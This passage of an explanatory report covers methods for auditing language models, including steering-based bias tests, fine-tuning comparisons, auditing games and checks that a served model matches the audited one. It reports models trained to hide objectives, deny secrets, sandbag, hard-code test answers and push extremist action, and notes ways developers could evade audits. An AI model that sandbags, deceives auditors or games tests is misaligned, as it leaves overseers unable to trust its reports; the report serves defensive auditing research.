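For the fourth step, they weight each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with women or men, so they don't need human labels. For the fifth, they first move every applicant to the same neutral position on the gender direction, because a profile may hint at gender even when it doesn't mention it:

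$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar{h}_0)\cdot\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the gender direction with length 1, $v$ is the same direction scaled to suit the model, $\bar{h}_0$ is the average activation for neutral texts, and $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.

Suppose $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0), $v$ is (0.5, 0), and the first number in $\bar{h}_0$ is 0.2. An applicant with activations of (0.8, 2) has $\rho = 0.6$, so her neutral position is (0.2, 2). Steering then moves her activations from (−0.3, 2) to (0.7, 2). The second number, which might describe her credit history, stays at 2.

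If the average predicted chance of bad credit is 34% at $\lambda = -1$, 30% at 0 and 26% at 1, a straight line through these points has a slope of −4 percentage points. This slope is the model's sensitivity to gender. With a threshold of 1 point, the model fails. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the threshold should be 1 or 5, so the auditor should set it before she sees the slope.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering had side effects. They calculated how much of the variation in predictions came from each of the most important other facts about an applicant, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering changed those shares by no more than 0.01, which was less than the change from adding a man's or woman's name to the prompt.

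The measure assumes that a concept such as gender lies along a single straight line in the activations, and some concepts don't. The result also depends on the texts used to find the direction. For a legal model called Saul-7B, directions for race from two sets of texts gave sensitivities of 19.7 and 4.6 on the same task, probably in part because the directions came from different layers. The range of $\lambda$ comes from those texts too, so −1 and 1 may be too extreme, or not extreme enough, for loan applications. If they are too extreme, they put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, and its behaviour there is weak evidence of its behaviour in use.

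### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the auditor has activations from a model before and after fine-tuning, she can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues tested a simple way of doing this without seeing the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words).
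3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts for each position.
4. Turn the averages into words.

The researchers mainly used two tools for the last step, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope puts the average difference in place of a word in a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, and records which words the model then predicts. For steering, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. With the model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on numbers, Patchscope produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". When the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

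The study covered 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some had learned false facts about baking, for instance, and others to give bad medical advice or keep a word secret in a guessing game. An AI agent worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it saw the activation results and could put five prompts to both versions of a model. With 50 prompts and no activation results, it did so for 39%. It got the details mostly right for 30% of the models with the activation results and for 1% without them.

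Minder and colleagues argue that these results are better than auditors should expect from ordinary models. When every fine-tuning example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions on those examples by favouring baking even on unrelated text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original models' values. Predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data, as expected, but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models.

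The traces also faded when the fine-tuning data was more varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A developer could therefore hide a planted behaviour from this method by mixing in ordinary text, though in some models this also weakened the behaviour. Unless the auditor knows that the fine-tuning was narrow, finding no traces is weak evidence that the model has no planted behaviour.

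The auditor doesn't necessarily need the version from immediately before the fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the comparison used a much earlier version, from before the model had learned to chat.

### Comparing a model with other models

When a new model has no earlier version to compare it with, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes comparing it with a panel of models that researchers have already studied.

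They first run the panel on the same texts and train one sparse autoencoder on all the models' activations together. An encoder produces a single list of features, $z$, and each model $i$ has its own decoder, $D_i$, which reconstructs that model's activations, $h_i$. Instead of a penalty on active features, they keep only the strongest ones. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors, each as a fraction of the natural variation in that model's activations:

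$$L = \sum_i \frac{\|h_i - D_i z\|^2}{\|h_i - \bar{h}_i\|^2}$$

This shared list of features is the atlas. When a new model arrives, the auditor keeps the atlas as it is and fits only a decoder $D_*$ that predicts the new model's activations $h_*$ from the panel's features. She can then see how strongly the new model uses features that already have labels. The part that the atlas can't predict is the residual:

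$$r = h_* - D_* z$$

She trains a second sparse autoencoder on the residual, and its features describe what is unusual about the new model compared with the panel.

Wu and Che used five open models to build two atlases, one without Mistral and one without Qwen, so that each omitted model could serve as the new one. They fine-tuned copies of both omitted models to pursue three odd goals: advertising an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs they report, the residual feature that differed most between affected and normal answers corresponded to the planted goal. For Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best from a method that compares two models ranked 9th. Steering against the top six residual directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100%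 of answers to none.

This test was easier than a real audit. Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing answers that showed the planted goal with answers that did not, so they already had prompts that brought out the goal. An auditor with such prompts would probably notice the dessert advertisements without an atlas. The method helped here by isolating the mechanism, and it's unclear how well it would work on a goal that hadn't yet appeared in any output.

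They also examined the ordinary Qwen model without planting anything. The residual contained a group of features about emergency powers, media shutdowns during unrest, and law and order. Steering against them lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on selected prompts, but had almost no effect on 100 questions about subjects such as mathematics and cooking.

But which features count as unusual depends on the panel. Wu and Che point out that these features might have disappeared from the residual if the panel had included models with training more like Qwen's. Similarly, if every model in the panel had learned to behave better during tests, that behavior would look normal in the atlas. A large residual can also be hard to interpret. The atlas left 73% of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained, but it still left 53% unexplained when Qwen was in the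 panel.

### Drawing out withheld abilities

An auditor who suspects sandbagging wants to know whether the model could score higher. With white-box access, she can copy the model, change the copy's weights and run the test again.

Auditors can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct answers. Suppose a model scores 30% on a chemistry test, then 80% after training on 50 solved problems that aren't in the test. Training on 50 problems probably can't add that much chemistry ability, so the model probably had most of it already. As a check, auditors can give the same training to a model they have good reason to think is bad at chemistry. If its score also jumps, the training added something useful, perhaps only the right format for an answer.

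If the score stays at 30%, the model may not know any more chemistry, or the training may have been too short or the wrong kind to bring out the rest of what it knows. The auditor also needs correct answers to train on, which is awkward when the ability is something like designing a weapon.

Adding noise avoids that problem, because she needs correct answers only to mark the test. She adds a small random number to every weight, runs the test, and repeats this with larger amounts of noise. An ordinary model's score should fall steadily. In a model that is holding back, the noise might disrupt that behavior before it destroys the knowledge, so the score would rise before it fell.

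A score that rises with added noise isn't always a sign of hidden ability, though. On a test with four options per question, a model that deliberately picks wrong answers might score 10%. Enough noise to ruin the model completely would make its answers random and raise the score to about 25%. The initial low score is already suspicious, since a model must be able to identify some correct answers to avoid them so consistently, but only a score clearly above 25% shows that the noise has uncovered that ability.

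Chance can also produce such a score. On 200 questions, a guessing model scores above 31% about 2% of the time. If the auditor tries 20 different amounts of noise and reports the best result, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one passes 31% by luck. She should repeat a promising setting with new random numbers and new questions. If no amount of noise raises the score, the model may still have been holding back, because the noise may have damaged its ability at the same time as it stopped the holding back.

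Auditors can also change a model's weights or activations to help estimate how badly it might behave in the worst case. According to Cyberey and colleagues, Zora Che and others showed in 2025 that such attacks help predict how vulnerable a model is to malicious prompts.

The access column below gives the least that each method needs.

| Method | Access | What it measures | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
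| Searching, rating and clustering training data | Outside-the-box; clustering by activations also needs an earlier version of the model | Examples that could have taught a behaviour | The examples may not resemble the behaviour, or may not have caused it |
| Linear probe | Grey-box | Whether a property can be read from the activations | The probe may detect a correlate |
| Sparse autoencoder | Grey-box, or only the data when reading text with another model | Which learned features are active | Features may be missing or have the wrong label |
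| Steering | White-box | Change in output after a change in activations | The direction may not match the concept, or the push may be unrealistic |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Grey-box for both versions; steering needs white-box | Average change in activations | Broad or mixed training leaves little trace |
| Reference feature atlas | Grey-box for the new model and the panel; steering needs white-box | Activations that the panel's features can't predict | Faults that the whole panel shares look normal |
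| Further training | White-box | Score after a small amount of training | The training may teach the ability, or fail to bring it out |
| Added noise | White-box | Score as the noise increases | Guessing or luck may look like hidden ability |

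## Do direct examinations find more than output tests?

Researchers need models with known faults to compare auditing methods. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, which the model shows only under certain conditions and doesn't disclose when asked. A second team then tries to find it.

The studies below build on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even where those programs make mistakes, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while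 the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers.

The result favours direct examination, but it comes from a single model, and only one team had black-box access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show which mattered. Their methods included unusual prompts as well as reading activations and searching the data. Later studies used more models and usually gave the auditor one tool at a time.

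### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but wouldn't say what they meant. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claimed not to know the user's gender.

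The auditor, a small language model, received the transcript of each conversation and the result of one tool, then guessed the secret. The main internal tools read the activations at a middle layer. Some turned these activations into the words they most resembled or predicted, and others used a sparse autoencoder to list the active features.

The best output-only tools were simple. In one, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes it. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The idea is that the model learned to keep secrets as an assistant and may not keep them when it writes as somebody else.

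| Secret | Questions | Transcript alone | Best internal tool | Best output-only tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 85.1 | – |
| Encoded instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 48.8 | – |
| User's gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 85.4 | – |
| Word | Direct | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Encoded instruction | Direct | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | Direct | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The figures for the encoded instruction are average scores out of 100 for the closest of five guesses.

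On ordinary questions, the researchers compared the internal tools only with the bare transcript. The best tool roughly doubled the auditor's success with the secret word and the instruction. As a check, they took the same readings from the models before the secret training. For the secret word, those readings made the auditor's guesses much worse than no readings, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more material.

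When questions directly asked the model to reveal its secret, the output-only tools did best in all three settings. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret internally, leaving little to find in its activations.

The table also makes the internal tools look better than they would in a real audit, because the best one changed from setting to setting. On direct questions, descriptions of autoencoder features scored 87.0 for the gender but 26.3 for the instruction. Matching activations to similar words scored 52.2 for the instruction, the best internal result, but only 57.9 for the gender. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had trouble choosing between them, whereas having the model write the user's message worked best every time.

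Cywiński and colleagues class that tool as black-box because the auditor sees only text. But an auditor with only a chat window can't use it, and can't write the opening words of the model's answers either.

### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into four versions of the same base model, for a total of 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from example conversations. They then trained every model not to confess, using a stricter method for half of them.

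The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had another tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools used only outputs and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They had the model finish an answer, write the user's message or continue raw text. A second language model supplied up to 100 varied inputs at once. The same three techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

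The five internal tools had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average. Steering the model towards honesty did worst, bringing the overall rate down to 22.3%.

The lead of the output-only tools also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Continuing raw text succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. This may be because a model that learned a behaviour from documents reproduces parts of them when it continues a text. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stricter training,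 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did 2.1 points better.

One tool could still work better than the others on a particular behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 with each of two output-only tools. No internal tool helped with the model that was kind to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts when it had the model write users' messages, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

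### Why evidence may not lead to the answer

Some tools produced good evidence but still didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's answers, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

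Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real one. Something similar happened with summaries from Petri, an automated tester that puts a model through many scenarios. With them, the agent found one model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a bias about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them.

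Even a relevant clue may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model, given an impossible programming problem, hard-coded the expected test answers and presented the code as a complete solution. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming-contest problems, which is close to the truth, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Someone who already knew the answer would have recognised the clue immediately, so a demonstration by a tool's inventors can make the tool look more useful than it will be in an audit.

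Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the tools better. But human auditors have had the same difficulty.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people built five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. To prove these two could do better, the red team gave each a secret password that restored its full performance. The other three models were benign, but two of them had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors. Marks and colleagues' game hadn't tested for false alarms in this way.

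The auditors, a blue team of similar size, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models. Nobody told them in between how they had done. They could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that they knew to be benign, but not with the other four. This is how confident they were that each model was sandbagging:

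| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its confidence percentages are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

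Output tests did badly. Cedar, which was sandbagging, imitated a weaker model's mistakes so closely that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was the trusted model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Trying different prompts misled the team further, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did.

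The probes gave better evidence. They correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, and did so more consistently than in any other model. But they also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked deceptive because the blue team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The auditors couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting, so they largely ignored them when reaching their verdict.

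Fine-tuning showed that Cedar was holding back. The blue team trained each model on a single correct answer from a test and then repeated the test, except for Yew, which it had no time to train. Cedar improved strongly on many tasks, and training on one science question raised its score on the hacking tasks by 17 points. Training on other tasks did not raise Oak's hacking score in this way, because Oak held back only on hacking tasks. The blue team ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking task, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

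But some benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, which kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they only had to copy the winning moves.

Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct example brought out both sandbaggers' full ability on the task. That would satisfy an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be. But an auditor checking a developer's claim that its model never hides its abilities would still have to find out whether a higher score came from hidden ability or from ordinary learning.

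Taylor and colleagues tried more internal tools after the game, when they already knew the answers. At the best noise level, adding noise to the weights raised accuracy by an average of 9% where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. Autoencoders showed some suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, such as one for acknowledging possible errors. But they also showed a feature labeled as refusing an unethical request in an ordinary Llama model that had received no such request. Taylor and colleagues don't think these tools would clearly have changed the result.

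### When nobody knows what to look for

The blue team at least knew the fault would be sandbagging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied how much the auditor knew. Their models behaved like ordinary assistants with almost everyone, but encouraged users with certain extreme views to take extreme action that would benefit a particular politician. In conversations written to elicit this behavior, models of three sizes showed it about 70% of the time.

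The researchers tried five output tests, with 30 answers from each model per test. The tests found nothing when the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or be secretly loyal to someone. They still found nothing when she also knew what kind of user would trigger the behavior. Once she knew the politician's name, the best result was 5 answers out of 30 (17%), and many tests still found nothing.

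A score of zero in 30 is weak evidence by itself, especially because the 30 answers came from 10 prompts, each repeated three times. But every model scored zero on every test until the auditor had the name.

The loyalty was hard to recognise even with full information. Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models, but the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations even before it was trained to be loyal. The auditor therefore has to compare answers about different politicians. For the middle-sized model, the five output tests found the behaviour in 18% of answers about the politician it was trained to be loyal to and in 4% to 8% of answers about four others.

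In principle, she could search for the loyalty by repeating this comparison with everyone the model might favour. With 100 candidates, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, she would need 100,000 conversations.

Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training conversations and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, 5 of the 7 conversations given the highest rating were planted. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were planted, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was.

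These counts are too small to establish how quickly the monitor gets worse as planted data becomes rarer. The 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 3, for example, is about 1% to 91%. But the counts do show that the monitor can work, because at the highest share of planted data, choosing seven conversations at random would produce five or more planted ones only about once in 2,000 tries. Still, a sample of 100 would have contained about a dozen planted conversations, so the monitor probably gave most of them a lower rating.

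The planted conversations were also openly alarming, so a monitor could detect them by looking for concerning text. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use data that looks harmless. Their experiment supports giving auditors the training data, but it doesn't show whether activations would have revealed the loyalty, because they tried no white-box method.

### A bias that the usual test missed

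Cyberey and colleagues looked for bias in models where nobody had planted anything. In the usual output test, the auditor states each loan applicant's gender in the prompt and compares the predictions. On this test, Llama 3.1 8B predicted bad credit for women only 0.7 percentage points less often than for men. Steering gave a sensitivity to gender of 5.1 points in the same direction. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the output test showed a bias of 1.1 points against women, but steering showed a sensitivity of 3.7 points in their favour.

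To find out which was right, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the applicants' stated gender with first names. With names given almost only to girls or almost only to boys, the gap for Llama rose to 4.3 points in women's favour. It shrank to 0.5 as they included more ambiguous names. For Fin-Llama3, the test with names showed a bias of 1.8 points in women's favour, which supports the direction of bias that steering had indicated.

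The sizes are harder to compare. The sensitivity is the change from a neutral position to a fully feminine one, so the full change from masculine to feminine would be twice as large, about 10 points for Llama. The similarity between 5.1 and 4.3 is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. First names also suggest other things about a person, such as age or ethnicity.

The check with names was an output test, so an auditor with black-box access could have found the bias if she had thought to use names. The internal test was useful here because it revealed that the first output test had missed something.

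Cyberey and colleagues ran this check only for credit. In another task, four models decided whether to convict a defendant from a single quotation. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. But steering towards the black end of the race direction made all four more likely to convict. Two sets of steering texts gave this same result, though both could be wrong. If the files a court gave the model stated each defendant's race, the output test would be the better guide to how the model treated defendants.

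Steering didn't raise an alarm everywhere. On university admissions and medical questions, both methods found differences of less than one point for most models.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

All of these studies except the bias audit used behaviours that researchers had planted. A common objection is that natural faults may be much harder to find.

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that more varied training hides. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in an earlier draft of their study. The models that kept a word or a gender secret had been trained without unrelated conversations, which made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. The figures in the table above come from new models, trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret material. In AuditBench, too, every model had a planted behaviour, so the agent never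 had to consider that there might be nothing to find.

Fine-tuning might also work less well on natural sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model with a goal to protect might perform well whenever it recognised training and keep holding back elsewhere, a strategy their sandbaggers did not have.

But planted behaviours can also be harder to find, since a red team builds them to defeat auditors. Cedar didn't have to work out when or how to fail, because the red team had trained the habit into it. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might have to reason about which questions to get wrong, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. It might also represent its own answers as deceptive, which would make the deception easier for a probe to detect. In a practice game, Taylor and colleagues used simpler sandbaggers. At least one had learned from examples of a model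 following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. In only 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

AuditBench suggests that these experiments can't reliably rank the methods, because the way a behaviour is planted may affect some methods more than others. With the same behaviours in the same base model, internal tools helped after one kind of training and hurt after another. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones, and recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways.

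With natural faults, nobody knows the right answers in advance. Cyberey and colleagues had to devise another test to check their result for credit, and the disagreement over convictions remains. Researchers can sometimes confirm a natural fault by removing its cause. Xiao and Aranguri did this by retraining OLMo 2 without the mislabelled examples their search had found. But they didn't ask a black-box team to look for the same fault, so nobody knows whether output tests alone would have found it.

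## How can an auditor tell that the model examined is the model in use?

When an auditor examines a model's activations or fine-tunes a copy, her findings apply to the weights she tested. They are not evidence about a different model, and they may not hold for a later version or for the same weights with a new system prompt. A developer can replace a model without anyone outside noticing, so the auditor needs an equivalent of the seals nuclear inspectors use to detect tampering.

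The model examined can differ from the model in use even when the developer isn't hiding the difference. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The version people could download was different. Meta's announcement called the ranked version experimental, but anyone who looked only at the ranking would have credited the score to the downloadable version.

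### Fingerprinting the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight in a model file produces an unrelated string. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the auditor hashes the weights she examined and later gets the same string from a file on the company's server, she can be confident that the files are identical.

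An auditor learns much less from a hash mismatch than from a match. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Going from 16 to 8 bits per weight, for example, shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 70. The quantised model may behave almost identically, but its hash is completely different. A hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so the auditor needs separate hashes for the system prompt, the filters and any adapters.

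Hashes are commonly used for open models, where users can check a download against the published hash. But a hash identifies only a stored file, and a company could show the auditor the right file while serving customers from another. If the company calculates the hash itself, the auditor has only a secondhand report.

### Comparing the answers

An auditor who can't see inside the server can compare answers. She asks the model she examined a set of questions, puts the same questions to the public service, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

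Checking whether the outputs of the model examined exactly match those of the model in use doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, always taking the most probable next token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

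Here is a simple two-sample test with invented numbers. The auditor asks each model 50 times to pick red, blue or green at random:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined model | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Public service | 15 | 15 | 20 |

*AgentProv* (2026), which applies this kind of test to a model's choice of tools, measures the distance between two such tables by squaring the differences in the shares and adding them up:

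$$T = (0.6 - 0.3)^2 + (0.3 - 0.3)^2 + (0.1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.18$$

To see whether chance could explain this, she pools all 100 answers, randomly splits them into two groups of 50 and recalculates the distance, repeating this thousands of times. If both sets came from the same model, the original distance should be typical of the distances from these random splits. Only about one split in a thousand gives a distance of 0.18 or more, so the p-value is about 0.001 and the two services probably differ.

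One question might not separate a particular pair of models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such questions and 250 requests per audit, then combine the p-values with a formula known as the Cauchy combination test:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\pi\right]\right)$$

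If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, which is still low even though four of the questions are uninformative. Miao and colleagues tried the method on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models and report high detection rates. They estimate that an audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

These tests compare behaviour, so they can't show why two services differ. Miao and colleagues found that small configuration changes could make a service fail even when the model was the same. An undisclosed system prompt or search tool could have the same effect. A failed test is still a reason for a safety auditor to ask the company what has changed.

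A company can also use the substitute for only some requests. Suppose the service in the example sends 20% of its requests to the other model. The expected shares become 54%, 30% and 16%, and the distance falls from 0.18 to 0.0072. Two samples of 50 from the same model differ by about 0.022 on average, so chance variation would hide the substitution. For evidence as strong as before, the auditor would need about 25 times as many answers, or 1,250 from each service. Cai and colleagues found the same problem with real models. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised version, their test detected it only about 5% of the time, which was also its false-alarm rate.

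A dishonest company could recognise the test questions and send them to the model the auditor examined, much as Volkswagen's cars switched on their full pollution controls during emissions tests. The auditor can make this harder by writing new questions that resemble ordinary use.

Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available from software alone, because even small changes in the weights alter them. But they also vary with the hardware, and a company can stop providing them.

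### Evidence of substitution

The best-documented survey of live services, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), is now two years old. It compared longer answers by counting the positions at which two texts agree. If texts from the same source agree more often than texts from different sources, the two sources have different distributions of answers. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made).

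They then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, when fewer than one would be expected to be flagged by chance. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

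The eleven services that failed weren't necessarily cheating, since a company could also fail the test by quantising the model, watermarking its text or making a programming mistake. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together AI saw none of the results before publication.

More recently, Miao and colleagues cite a study that found deceptive claims "at a meaningful scale" among unofficial services that resell access to models. All of this evidence concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models. It shows that customers can't assume they are getting the model named, but it isn't evidence that a developer has given an auditor a different model from the one its customers use.

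Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Gao and colleagues could usually detect a model they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, even when the test prompts were unrelated to those examples. But they weren't trying to hide the change. A developer who trained a model to misbehave only after a rare trigger, and to answer everything else as before, might pass.

### Attestation by secure hardware

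With attestation, the chip itself provides evidence of what it is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
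2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model.
3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. The report includes a random number from the auditor, so that nobody can send her an old one, and an encryption key that ties her connection to this particular enclave.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with the ones she expects. To find out what software a hash stands for, she or someone she trusts builds the program from its public source code and checks that the result has the same hash.

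To show that the enclave is running the model the auditor examined, the report must also cover the weights, and their hash must match the one she recorded during her examination. Even then, the report covers only that enclave. The company could run a different model on another machine, so customers' software would need to check a report for each connection.

The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys safe and not to collude with the cloud provider. She can't inspect the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed. The software she can inspect may have a weakness, such as a remote login that lets an administrator change the program after the chip has signed the report.

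Running a model in an enclave slows it modestly on one chip. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100, the enclave reduced tokens per second by 15% for one request at a time but by 3% for 64 at once. The first token took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64. The largest models need many chips working together, which the trials so far haven't included.

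### From the Anthropic pilot to Gemini

The non-profit OpenMined ran the first trial across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public material. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the rest was spent writing, reviewing and approving the code. The pilot showed that the two organisations could work through the procedure together, but it didn't show anything about a model that Anthropic sells. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*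 acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve the main goal of protecting real confidential material.

Two evaluations announced in August 2026 tested a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one H100. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the purpose was to hide the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

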